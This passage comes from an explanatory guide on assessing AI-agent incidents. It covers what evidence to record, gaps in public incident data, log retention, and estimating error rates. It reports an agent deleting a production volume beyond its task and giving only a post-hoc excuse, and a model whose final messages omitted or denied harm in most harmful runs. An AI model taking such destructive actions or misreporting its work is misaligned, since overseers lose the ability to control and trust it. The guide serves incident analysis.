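| Whether the hazard is on the list | The user's request, the tool calls with their arguments, and the credentials the agent used |
| Severity | The loss before anyone restored anything |
| Exposure | The state of the system just before the call, such as which database the tests were using |
| Controllability | The times of the action, the first warning and the recovery, and whether the backups worked |
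| The tier | Which checks were active, and what a person saw and approved |
| Whether the case still applies | The exact versions of the model, the agent software and the tools |

Public reports seldom contain all this. Kumar and colleagues could not determine the agent's tool access in any of their 487 records, and for 390 the sources had no information on how the safeguards had performed. Information about reversibility and financial loss was also too incomplete to analyse. A team will usually learn more from one detailed post-mortem than from many short catalogue entries.

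The agent's own explanation is poor evidence for a rating, and the command and the token's permissions are better evidence. When Crane asked the PocketOS agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but the agent produced the explanation only after being asked. In Wang and colleagues' replications, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs.

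Full logs can contain private data, so Ezell and colleagues recommend publishing redacted versions and keeping the complete ones for investigators. They suggest a default storage period that a company can extend after an incident or for riskier uses. They cite Anthropic, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. Thirty days would have been too short for the developer who discovered the $2,400 bill after six months. For actions whose harm builds up slowly, a team should keep its logs at least until someone has checked the result.

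A company's own logs also include the actions that went well, so it can calculate an error rate. If a shop issues 40 refunds a day and finds three wrong ones in a year, its error rate is three in 14,600, or about 1 in 4,900. The true rate may be higher because staff can miss errors, but the shop can get a closer estimate by checking a random sample of the refunds that nobody complained about.
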